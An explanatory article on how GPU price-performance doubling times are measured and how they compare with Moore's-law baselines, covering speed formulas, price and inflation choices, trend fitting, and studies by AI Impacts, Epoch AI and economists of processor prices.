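# GPU price-performance since 2008: measured doubling times compared with Moore's law

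## What does a doubling time of GPU price-performance measure?

GPU price-performance is the computing speed per dollar of a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. GPUs began as chips for drawing images, mainly in video games, and later became the main hardware for training and running AI systems. People who forecast AI care how fast price-performance rises because it helps determine how much computing a future budget will buy. They usually state the pace as a doubling time, the number of years computing per dollar takes to double at a steady rate, and compare it with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Published estimates of GPU doubling times range from under two years to about five. Much of the spread comes from researchers' choices about which calculations to count, which price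 to divide by and which chips to include.

### Speed

Computers store the numbers for this kind of work in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, uses some digits and an exponent. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is the usual measure of a chip's arithmetic speed, and current GPUs can perform trillions of these operations per second (TFLOP/s).

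The number on a specification sheet is peak performance, which the maker calculates from the design of the chip:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed

NVIDIA, the largest GPU maker, calls the general-purpose arithmetic units on its chips CUDA cores. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in one cycle, or tick of the chip's clock, so it counts for two operations per cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). For the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, NVIDIA lists 21,760 CUDA cores and a clock of 2,407 MHz. Multiplying 21,760 by 2 and by 2.407 billion gives 104.8 TFLOP/s, which matches the figure on NVIDIA's specification sheet. Real programs fall short of this peak, partly because the clock is the "boost" speed, which the chip reaches only when power and temperature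 allow.

The formula can also be used to find mistakes. In the same document, NVIDIA lists the older RTX 3080 at 34.1 TFLOP/s, but the formula gives 29.8 from the card's core count and clock speed, so the higher number appears to be an error. A researcher who copied it would overstate the card's speed by about 14%.

A GPU's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal places according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). FP16 uses 16 bits, so it takes half the memory and runs faster on hardware built for it. It is less precise, but much AI work doesn't need the precision of FP32. NVIDIA introduced hardware built for FP16 in 2016. In 2017 it added tensor cores, units that do only the matrix arithmetic used in AI. A first-generation tensor core could multiply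 two 4×4 grids of FP16 numbers and add a third grid in a single cycle, which is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, compared with one of each for a CUDA core. On the RTX 5090 the tensor cores reach 419 TFLOP/s in FP16, four times the card's FP32 speed.

### Price

With a speed in hand, the definition is a division:

price-performance = FLOP/s ÷ price

The release price is the maker's list price, or the reported price, when the chip first went on sale. The street price is what buyers pay in shops or from resellers at a given date. For *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), a study by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, Asya Bergal collected both kinds and judged street prices closer to what people actually paid. The two can diverge quickly. AMD's Radeon HD 5850 was released at $259 and sold for $184.90 in March 2011, so the same chip gave 40% more FLOP/s per dollar. Street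 prices can also rise, as they did in 2017, when AI Impacts believes cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards.

Release prices are easy to find for gaming cards but harder to find for data-center GPUs, the models sold for servers. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to estimate the price of NVIDIA's B300 from information about the multi-GPU platform that contains it. These prices don't show what large companies pay for bulk orders, and they exclude running costs such as electricity and cooling.

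### From growth rate to doubling time

Suppose price-performance grows by a fraction g every year, so that 30% growth means g = 0.30. After T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Setting it equal to 10 instead gives the tenfold time, ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g). Since ln 2 ÷ ln 10 is 0.301,

doubling time = 0.301 × tenfold time

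| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 | 4-fold |
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 6-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 14-fold |
| 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 | 31-fold |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1,024-fold |

Doubling times are more sensitive to the growth rate when growth is slow. An increase in annual growth from 15% to 20% shortens the doubling time by more than a year, while an increase from 41% to 46% shortens it by about two months. Two long doubling times can therefore differ by a year even when the growth rates are close.

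Authors also report the same trend in different units. AI Impacts tracks the price of a unit of speed, which falls, while most others track speed per dollar, which rises. If the price falls 17% a year, price-performance rises 20% a year (1 ÷ 0.83), and a 50% fall is a 100% rise. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, also gives growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year. Its figure for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 is 0.122 a year. Dividing 1 by 0.122 gives a tenfold time of about 8.2 years, and multiplying that by 0.301 gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

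### Fitting a trend

Individual chips scatter around the trend, so researchers fit a line through many of them. They plot the logarithm of each chip's price-performance against its release date. Steady percentage growth makes a straight line on this plot because every doubling adds the same height. The standard method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the line's slope β. The annual growth rate is then e^β − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β, which matches the formula above because β equals ln(1 + g).

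Fitting one straight line assumes a constant rate. If the rate changed halfway through the period, the fit combines the two rates into one that may be wrong for both halves.

The standard error of the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β² times the standard error of the slope β, so for the same uncertainty in the slope, a trend half as steep has a doubling time four times as uncertain. The estimate also tends to be less certain when it is based on fewer chips. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval is 2.24 to 2.72 years for all 470 GPUs in its dataset and 1.54 to 3.13 years for the 26 that AI researchers commonly used.

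The doubling time also depends on which chips are included. A line fitted to every chip shows how the typical model on sale improves, but it gives an obscure card the same weight as a bestseller, a practice that Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize. A line fitted to only the best chip at each date shows how the best price-performance available to a buyer improves. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years for all 470 GPUs in its dataset and 2.95 years for the 57 with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in their month. Fitting only the best chips leaves few data points. Epoch AI counted nine behind one of AI Impacts' estimates and thought that too few to trust.

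The "best" GPU can also mean the fastest. Del Sozzo and colleagues pick each year's fastest data-center GPU regardless of price, even if another GPU offers more speed per dollar. Other series weight chips by sales. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI averages performance per dollar weighted by each chip's share of spending, using a measure of speed other than plain FLOP/s. The result leans toward NVIDIA's expensive hardware because buyers spent the most on it.

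### Two cards, 2017 and 2025

Two gaming cards show how the arithmetic works. NVIDIA's announcement, *Introducing The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, The World's Fastest Gaming GPU* (Burnes, 2017), gave the card a starting price of $699 and a sale date of 10 March 2017. *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce GTX 1080 Ti* (Smith, 2017) lists 3,584 CUDA cores and a boost clock of 1,582 MHz, which gives 11.3 TFLOP/s in FP32. The RTX 5090, with 104.8 TFLOP/s, followed on 30 January 2025 at a launch list price of $1,999 (NVIDIA, 2025).

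The older card therefore offered 16.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the newer one 52.4 billion, a 3.23-fold rise in 7.9 years. For two points the formula becomes

doubling time = years between them × ln 2 ÷ ln(ratio)

and 7.9 × 0.693 ÷ 1.173 comes to about 4.7 years, or growth of 16% a year. The speed itself rose more than ninefold. The near tripling of the price ate up most of that.

These prices are in nominal dollars, and a dollar bought more in 2017 than in 2025. The US consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases, rose from 243.801 in March 2017 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2017) to 317.671 in January 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2025). In January 2025 dollars, the GTX 1080 Ti cost $911 and offered 12.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar. With this adjustment, the rise in price-performance becomes 4.21-fold and the doubling time drops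 to 3.8 years. Adjusting for inflation always shortens the doubling time when general prices have risen, because it raises the prices of older chips relative to newer ones.

Researchers disagree about whether to adjust prices for inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues keep nominal prices so that readers can compare their results with official and academic price studies, and leave any adjustment to the reader. Our World in Data adjusts, after some debate within its team. Nobody has a good price index for AI goods, so the team settled on consumer prices, which at least show what else the money could have bought. For forecasting, consistency matters most. Someone who projects AI budgets in constant dollars needs price-performance in constant dollars too. Over the eight years between these two cards, mixing constant and nominal dollars would put the amount of computing off by about 30%.

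The choice of number format changes the doubling time more than adjusting for inflation does. Smith lists the GTX 1080 Ti's native FP16 speed as one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed. Comparing that FP16 speed with the RTX 5090's tensor cores gives a doubling time of under ten months, which is unrealistic because anyone with the old card would have run the work in FP32. Using the old card's FP32 speed for both formats, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do for chips without FP16 hardware, gives 2.1 years in nominal dollars. Epoch AI found 20 GPUs whose FP16 speeds were about 60 times slower than their FP32 speeds and dropped those FP16 figures as probable errors. Smith's table suggests that at least some of them were correct.

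Two cards are too few to establish a trend, even once the number format and the treatment of inflation are fixed. Smith's table includes three other NVIDIA cards from the period, and any of them could have been the starting point. The speeds below are for FP32, calculated from core counts and boost clocks, and the prices are nominal.

| Starting card | On sale | List price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Doubling time to the RTX 5090 |
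|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | $649 | 9.3 | 3.9 years |
| GTX 1080 | May 2016 | $599 | 14.8 | 4.8 years |
| Titan X | August 2016 | $1,200 | 9.1 | 3.4 years |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | $699 | 16.2 | 4.7 years |

The Titan X and the GTX 1080 Ti use the same GPU design with the same number of active cores. NVIDIA released them seven months apart at very different prices, which alone changes the doubling time by more than a year. The GTX 1080 launched at two list prices, $599 for partners' cards and $699 for NVIDIA's own "Founders" edition. Using the higher price would shorten the doubling time from 4.8 years to 4.2.

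The doubling time also depends on which card ends the comparison. The RTX 5090 is the fastest card in its family but offers the fewest FLOP/s per dollar. If the comparison ends with the RTX 5070 Ti, which offers 58.7 billion FLOP/s per dollar at $749, the doubling time since the GTX 1080 Ti falls to 4.3 years. Gains also vary between generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* reports a 132% gain in FP32 speed from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090 but only 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, so a comparison ending with the RTX 4090 would include the large gain and leave out the small one.

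A least-squares line through the four older cards and the four desktop cards that NVIDIA announced in January 2025 gives a doubling time of about 3.9 years in nominal dollars. Even eight cards are a thin basis for a trend, because they fall into two clusters with none between 2017 and 2025, so the line can't reflect any changes within that gap.

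## What is the Moore's-law pace that GPUs are compared with?

People usually judge whether a 3.9-year doubling time is slow for GPUs by comparing it with Moore's law. They use that name for three trends: growth in the number of transistors on a chip, in the speed of the chip, and in the amount of computing a dollar buys. GPU price-performance measures the third, but writers often compare it with the two-year doubling of the transistor count.

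### Transistors, speed and computing per dollar

In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which implied 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975, he revised the doubling time to two years. People also quote 18 months, a figure that *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) traces to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, a new generation of memory chips with four times as many bits arrived about every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months.

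None of these figures includes a price. Flamm links transistors to dollars with an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology roughly halved the area of a transistor. If the cost of processing silicon had stayed flat, the cost of a transistor would have halved too, falling 21% a year when generations came three years apart and almost 30% a year when they came every two years. But in figures that Intel showed its shareholders in 2015, the cost of processing a square millimeter rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, while the area per transistor fell to 4% of its starting value. The cost per transistor therefore halved only about every 3.8 years, while the area halved about every 2.6. These figures are uncertain. Intel's 2012 presentation has the cost per transistor halving every 2.6 years between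 2004 and 2012, but its 2015 presentation has it halving every 4.2 years over the same period. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed how it measured the area.

The speed of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, is usually measured with test programs from the non-profit Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which include tasks such as weather prediction and compiling code. On the floating-point tests, Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by 64% a year from 1995 to 2000 (doubling every 1.4 years), about 34% a year from 2000 to 2004 (every 2.4 years), and about 25% a year from 2005 to 2016 (every 3.1 years). Yet Intel kept introducing new manufacturing generations about every two years until 2014. Moore's law in its transistor sense therefore continued for about a decade after the rapid gains in speed ended.

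### The long price series

The expected pace for computing per dollar comes from price series that begin long before the microchip. Many of them measure computing speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) instead of FLOP/s. An instruction is a single command to the processor, such as to add two numbers or fetch one from memory.

The longest series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with a person working by hand. One unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Nordhaus measured early machines by how long they took to add, mainframes by a formula that also counts memory and input speed, and modern computers by benchmarks such as SPEC. He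 calculated cost by spreading the yearly cost of owning the machine over 2,000 hours of use and adding running costs, all adjusted for inflation.

By this measure, a calculation became about 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. Before then, productivity rose by around 3% a year, about as fast as in the rest of the economy. Since then, it has risen quickly but unevenly. Nordhaus reports growth of 29% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s and 74% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to the slope β defined earlier, so they correspond to doubling times of 2.4 years and 0.9 years.

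Other researchers built shorter series. Koh and Magee (2006), like Nordhaus, took much of their data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's data to 2014 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection of CPU prices in their 2008 road map for simulating brains on computers. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) brings these studies together and gives the rates below. The Nordhaus rows come from a 2001 version of his work.

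| Series | Span | Measure | Tenfold time (years) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | standard operations per second | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Nordhaus | 1980–2001 | standard operations per second | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | MIPS | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | FLOP/s | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 1940–2014 | MIPS | 5.2 | 1.6 |
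| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 2000–2014 | MIPS | 4.0 | 1.2 |

AI Impacts concluded that computing per dollar had probably risen tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. It also estimated that FLOP/s per dollar had risen tenfold every 7.7 years since the 1940s, which people round to eight. Tenfold in four years is a doubling time of 1.2 years, and tenfold in eight is 2.4. Epoch AI's doubling time for 470 GPUs is 2.46 years, about twice as long as under the first version of Moore's law and almost the same as under the second. A writer can therefore use the same GPU data to report that GPUs have fallen behind the historical trend or that they have kept to it.

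The starting date explains part of the gap. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) put growth since 1900 at 30 to 35% a year, a doubling time of 2.3 to 2.6 years. Four slow decades in that period lowered the average. The unit also matters, because MIPS per dollar has risen tenfold every five to six years since the 1940s, noticeably faster than FLOP/s per dollar. The FLOP/s figure comes from one dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years for a tenfold rise. The only other FLOP/s source, a Wikipedia table, gave about four years, but AI Impacts found it dubious, and it had only two entries from before 1990.

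Neither baseline matches GPU measurements exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom use FLOP/s measured with a test program called LINPACK, while most GPU studies use the peak speed from the specification sheet. Sandberg and Bostrom also give prices in constant 2007 dollars, while Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust GPU prices for inflation. The four-year figure is better for judging whether progress slowed when GPUs took over from CPUs, because it describes the decades just before, while the eight-year figure suits the question of whether today's pace is unusual for the computer age.

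### The dispute over processor prices

Economists disagree about whether CPUs kept the faster pace after the mid-2000s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Producer Price Index for microprocessors, which measures what producers charge, fell 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that most of this slowdown was a measurement error. The index uses a matched-model method, which compares the price of each chip with the price of the same chip a period earlier. This works when makers cut the prices of old chips as better ones appear. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of the chips it introduced from 2010 to 2012. If a $200 chip stays at $200 while a new one that is 30% faster goes on sale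 at the same price, buyers get more for their money, but the index records no change.

Byrne and colleagues used a hedonic index instead, which estimates by regression how price depends on quality and then asks how much prices fell at constant quality. For each pair of adjacent years they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 if the price is from the later year, otherwise 0)

so that d gives the yearly price change for a given score. They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, because they suspected that list prices for older chips no longer matched what large customers paid. Their sample had 177 Intel desktop chips with SPEC scores, about half of those on Intel's lists. They also ran the regression with all prices, and with technical features such as clock speed and the number of cores in place of the score.

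| Price decline per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC scores, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

A price that falls 42% a year halves every 1.3 years, while one that falls 6% a year takes about 11 years to halve. The table also shows that most of the slowdown comes back when technical features are used instead of SPEC scores.

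Flamm found a real slowdown in price declines after controlling for technical features such as clock speed, cores, memory and power use. He collected Intel's desktop list prices from 1996 to 2014 and ran a regression for each of 162 pairs of successive price lists. His preferred index fell about 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, and 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, slightly less than the official index did. The declines did not slow smoothly, since prices fell 35% a year between 2006 and 2009.

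His main objection to the rival index is that a chip's price reflects what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so a regression that controls only for speed leaves out production cost. In an artificial market where he set the true price drop at $10, such a regression estimated a drop of $75. He also cites Sawyer and So (2017), who added technical features to the SPEC regression and found much slower price declines. They also noted that Intel usually sells most of a chip's volume after the first four quarters, which are the only ones included in the preferred index of Byrne and colleagues.

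In partial reply, the three economists pointed out that Flamm's kind of regression implies that chip quality did not improve at all between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising. They think clock speed, which had stalled, dominated the estimate. Flamm had also compared list prices with online shop prices for 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006. They replied that this is weak evidence about large computer makers, which may have had discounts that small buyers and shops did not get. Nobody outside Intel has the transaction prices that could settle the point.

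Both indexes are also a poor match for GPU comparisons because they don't measure performance per dollar. In the SPEC regressions for 2006 to 2013, a chip with a 10% higher score cost roughly 20 to 30% more, so the index gives speed gains more than proportional weight. Two averages in the same paper allow a simpler estimate. List prices of new desktop chips fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and their performance, with credit for multiple cores, rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing 1.29 by 0.89 gives growth of 45% a year, or a doubling time of about 1.9 years. If prices had stayed flat, Flamm's 25% a year for performance would give a doubling time of 3.1 years. By either estimate, CPUs were already improving more slowly than the 1.2-year baseline when researchers were comparing GPUs with it.

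*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, matching SPEC scores with inflation-adjusted release prices. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing on CPUs fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, then more slowly. Their regression lets the rate change only in 2005 and 2015, years they chose in advance, so it could not have found a break in 2010, when Flamm's index slows. Their scores also come mainly from high-end servers, while Flamm studied desktop chips.

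### The Kurzweil curve

Others argue that no fixed doubling time is right because the trend is accelerating. The best-known evidence for this is a plot of computing per dollar since 1900 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The points bend upward even on a logarithmic scale. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), added a recent gaming card to the plot, AMD's RX 7600, at 21.4 TFLOP/s for $269.99. The fitted curve had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which would keep shrinking. By 2030 it would make computing about 1,000 times cheaper, compared with roughly 10 times on an ordinary exponential. The post attributes the longer doubling times in GPU studies to their short time spans, which cover a single technology as it matures and its progress slows.

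Academic work gives the idea some support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six of Koh and Magee's series and rejected steady exponential growth in all of them. But five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century, and a series that grew slowly before 1944 and quickly afterwards, as Nordhaus describes, would also fail that test even if its growth were not accelerating today.

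One commenter on the LessWrong post asked for a theoretical reason to expect such a curve and noted that transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. The poster replied that the plot shows price, which can fall even if chips stop getting faster, and conceded that the equation was an "eyeballed" fit to Kurzweil's line. Another commenter, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware to time each hundredfold gain. The first, starting in 1997, took six years, the second nine and the third eleven, so the doubling time had lengthened from 0.9 years to about 1.7.

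A third objection concerned number formats. A table that the poster added during the discussion lists the 8-bit speed of the matrix units in Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip. For NVIDIA's RTX 4090, it lists only the speed of the general-purpose units, although the card's tensor cores are about eight times faster at 8-bit work. The post itself gives the RX 7600's speed as FP32 in the text and as 8-bit in the table.

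The forecast also appears to have been too high. The RX 7600, which anchored the curve, offered about 79 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At a doubling time of 0.93 years, that figure should have passed 165 billion by January 2025, but the RTX 5070 Ti, which NVIDIA announced that month, offers 58.7 billion. This is a rough test, since the two cards come from different makers.

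## Did the pace fall after 2008?

Most of the long price series use CPU data and stop before GPUs became the main hardware for AI, so they can't show whether the old pace continued. Four studies published between 2017 and 2022 tried to answer this question with data on GPUs of all kinds, from cheap gaming cards to server chips. Their FP32 doubling times range from 1.5 to 5.1 years. Over 15 years, the computing that a dollar buys would grow about 1,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

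### The 2017 check

AI forecasters often assume that computing will keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, which in 2017 seemed to be tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) checked whether that rate still held.

Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, reported an apparent slowdown and suggested that long-run series work only because they cover ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, so a single machine's figure can be off a thousandfold without spoiling the trend line. Errors matter much more over a few years. Computing per dollar would rise about 18-fold in five years at the old pace, but only 2.6-fold at a rate of tenfold every 12 years, so a sevenfold error in one figure is enough to make one pace look like the other.

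The researchers ran into many errors. They looked for speeds measured with LINPACK or a similar test, but found results from a mix of test programs and some FLOP/s figures with no explanation. In two cases, the same test gave substantially different results for the same machine at different times, apparently because someone had updated the test. The researchers repeatedly got implausible results and then looked for the mistake, and they warned that this process tends to miss mistakes that produce plausible results.

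The researchers chose GPUs because nothing else offered as much computing for the money. The cheapest of a few popular CPUs cost about $0.71 per billion FLOP/s, and top supercomputers cost about $3. Renting computers from a cloud provider had cost around a hundred times as much as other options in 2015, and the price had only halved since.

The first of two datasets combines peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia's lists of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and of Xeon Phi, a line of Intel processors for similar work. It leaves out chips without a price. The pace was judged by eye from a chart of FP32 speed per dollar over time, without fitting a line. The best speed per dollar had improved by between 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) in eight years and tenfold in ten years. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes 10 to 16 years and a doubling takes 3.0 to 4.8 years.

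The second dataset used benchmark scores and current prices instead of peak speeds and launch prices. The website PassMark scores GPUs with its own test program and ranks them by score per dollar. AI Impacts used archived copies of the ranking to see how the top 50 had changed. The highest scores per dollar were unreliable, because cards that looked extremely cheap one year had vanished the next, while a real advance in hardware should have stayed on sale. AI Impacts therefore tracked the 95th percentile, roughly the third-best card of the 50. Score per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, a tenfold increase about every 12 years.

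PassMark scores aren't FLOP/s, so only their growth rate can be compared with other series. But the two datasets use different measures of both speed and price, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

The result applies only to FP32. In FP64, the 64-bit format scientists use for high precision, computing per dollar had not improved in five years and had become markedly worse. One reason, according to *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), is that gaming GPUs usually have one FP64 unit for every 32 FP32 units, while scientific computing GPUs usually have one for every two. Makers were giving up FP64 speed on most cards to get more FP32 speed, so AI Impacts set the FP64 figures aside. Epoch AI did the same five years later.

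AI Impacts concluded that FP32 computing per dollar was growing more slowly than both the long-run trends of tenfold every four years and tenfold every eight years. But it found no sign that the pace had slowed between 2011 and 2017. The best price-performance available had not improved for almost a year, but similar pauses were common throughout the data.

### Street prices and the 5% filter

Asya Bergal's follow-up for AI Impacts, published in March 2020, used much more data. Bergal first collected release prices and peak speeds from Wikipedia's lists and from searches for "popular GPUs" and "popular deep learning GPUs", and converted the prices to 2019 dollars. To track the cheapest computing available, Bergal fitted an exponential trend to the lowest price per FLOP/s at ten-day intervals. That price fell about 17% a year from late 2007 to January 2020, a rate at which it drops tenfold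 in 12.5 years and price-performance doubles every 3.8 years.

The lowest price had not fallen since 2017, when it reached $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. To check whether the dataset had missed a better card, AI Impacts offered $20 in a Facebook group of about 750 people to anyone who could name one. After two months, nobody had claimed the money. The lowest price had also stalled between early 2009 and 2011, so Bergal didn't take the new pause as proof of a lasting slowdown.

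Release prices don't reflect later discounts, and some of the best-value GPUs at any time are older models that have become cheaper. To track street prices, Bergal collected 38,138 PassMark prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020 and matched them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp, an online hardware database. The prices appear to come from Amazon, Newegg and eBay.

These data include flukes, such as a seller clearing out one or two cards far below the normal price, which are too few to build an AI system. To filter them out, Bergal dropped the cheapest 5% of prices per FLOP/s in each ten-day window and fitted the trend to the lowest remaining price from each window. The dataset averages about 120 prices per window, so the filter typically drops about six. For FP16, which fewer GPUs support, Bergal used 30-day windows.

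The filter may also bias the trend because it drops a fixed share of the prices rather than a fixed number. If PassMark kept listing old cards as new ones arrived, the total would grow and the filter would drop more of the good offers each year, making the trend look slower than it was.

Bergal's results for the three kinds of arithmetic were as follows. A multiply-add is the combined multiplication and addition that tensor cores perform.

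| Arithmetic | Tenfold time, release prices (years) | Tenfold time, street prices (years) | 95% interval, street prices | Doubling time, street prices (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 | 16.3–18.1 | 5.1 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 | 8.8–11 | 3.0 |
| FP16 multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 | 4–5.2 | 1.4 |

Bergal preferred the street prices and gave overall estimates of 17, 10 and 5 years for a tenfold price drop. The price rise during the 2017 cryptocurrency boom doesn't explain the slow FP32 trend, since a fit that stops at the end of 2016 still gives 16 years. The same check for FP16 is less useful because it covers only two years and Bergal's two figures for it conflict. Prices falling 14% a year would take about 15 years to drop tenfold, not the stated eight.

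The FP32 interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years is too narrow. It comes from bootstrapping, which refits the trend to many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. An ordinary bootstrap treats the points as independent, but the cheapest card in one ten-day window is often still the cheapest in the next, so the points repeat much of the same information.

A second set of street prices, from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, gave estimates outside that interval. It contained 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018. The tenfold time was about 12 years using these prices alone and about 16 years when they were combined with the PassMark prices. Bergal used the Kaggle data only as a check because some prices were clearly wrong. For example, it listed very cheap FirePro S7150 cards in 2014, two years before that card came out.

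The FP16 figures are an even less certain guide to the future, because they cover only about five years and include one-off gains. NVIDIA's first GPUs with FP16 hardware devoted little of the chip to it, and later ones devoted more. Bergal thought that FP16 might simply have been catching up. The multiply-add series also combines two kinds of hardware, starting with ordinary FP16 units and ending with tensor cores, some of which raised price-performance by about half an order of magnitude in a single jump. Price-performance in this series rose tenfold every 4.5 years, or 1.1 orders of magnitude over five years. Without the jump, the rise would be about 0.6 orders of magnitude, or tenfold in roughly eight years, which is close to the estimates for plain FP16.

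### Median Group's data and Epoch AI's 470 GPUs

In 2018, the research organization Median Group reported much faster progress, with FP32 price-performance doubling every 1.5 years across 223 NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Median Group later corrected its estimates after Epoch AI pointed out errors. Epoch AI doesn't describe the errors, and its tables still list 1.5 years, so it is unclear whether that figure predates the correction. Either way, Epoch AI's 2022 study largely replaces Median Group's estimate because it includes the same GPUs and many more.

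The additional GPUs came from the dataset of Sun and colleagues, which covers 4,031 Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products released since 2000, including 1,929 GPUs. Sun and colleagues studied transistors, speed and power use but not prices, but Epoch AI had both price and speed for 413 of the GPUs. It merged the two datasets, then removed chips from before 2006 and duplicates, including versions of a product with essentially the same specifications, such as NVIDIA's Tesla K40c and K40d. This left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

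Two choices by Sun and colleagues could affect the result. They calculated speed from the base clock, which a chip can sustain, not the higher boost clock that makers usually advertise. This wouldn't change the trend if the gap between the two clocks stayed the same, but it adds noise if the merged data contain both kinds of speed. For cards with more than one GPU chip, such as the Tesla K80, they counted only one chip. Dividing that speed by the price of the whole card would halve the K80's price-performance. Epoch AI doesn't mention a correction for this.

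Dropping the early chips matters for any claim about the years before 2008. Epoch AI listed 15 entries from before 2006, nearly all of them NVIDIA GeForce cards. It found no FLOP/s figure in the makers' specifications for 14 of them, so it couldn't tell how Median Group had arrived at the speeds. The points also looked suspicious on the chart. Even with reliable speeds, the cards would have been hard to compare with later ones, because people barely used GPUs for general computing before 2005, and CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming them, didn't exist until 2007.

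Chip design changed in the same period. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's earlier GPUs had separate units for different steps in drawing an image. Starting with the Tesla design in 2006, the company replaced them with identical cores that could do a wider range of work. The peak-speed formula multiplies the number of arithmetic units by what each can do, so it means little for a chip whose units can't all work on the same calculation. Keeping even a few such chips could have changed the estimate noticeably, because points at the start of a period strongly affect the slope of a fitted line.

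Epoch AI then fitted trends in peak speed and speed per dollar to all 470 GPUs and to several subsets. Speeds are in FP32 except in the FP16 row.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar (years, with 95% interval) | Doubling time of FLOP/s (years, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 (2.14–2.51) |
| With FP16 figures | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 2.91 (1.94–5.83) |
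| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 (1.69–2.43) |
| Best of each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 (2.40–3.30) |

In the first row, speed per dollar grew almost as fast as speed. The difference implies that the price of a typical GPU model rose by just under 2% a year, so most of the gain in speed over this period was also a gain in speed per dollar.

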